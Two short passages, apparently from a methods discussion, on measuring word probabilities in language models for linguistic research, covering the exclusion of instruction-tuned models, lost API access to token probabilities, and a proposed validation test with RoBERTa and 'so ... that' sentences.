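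Wang and colleagues left out models trained to follow instructions because that training alters next-word probabilities. The version of a model from before such training is therefore safer to use. Researchers can't calculate the score at all for many commercial models. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI removed access to arbitrary token probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted their paper. If a model returns only text, prompting is the only one of these methods that works.

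Zhou and colleagues' "so ... that" sentences would be a good first test of the substitute. If a left-to-right model gave "so" a high score in the causal excess sentences and a lower one in the others, as RoBERTa did, researchers could use the measure on much larger models with more confidence. A failure would be harder to explain, because either the model or the list of rival words could be at fault. Testing RoBERTa with the same short list would help to show which. If its score for "so" hardly changed when only the listed words were counted, the list would probably be adequate.
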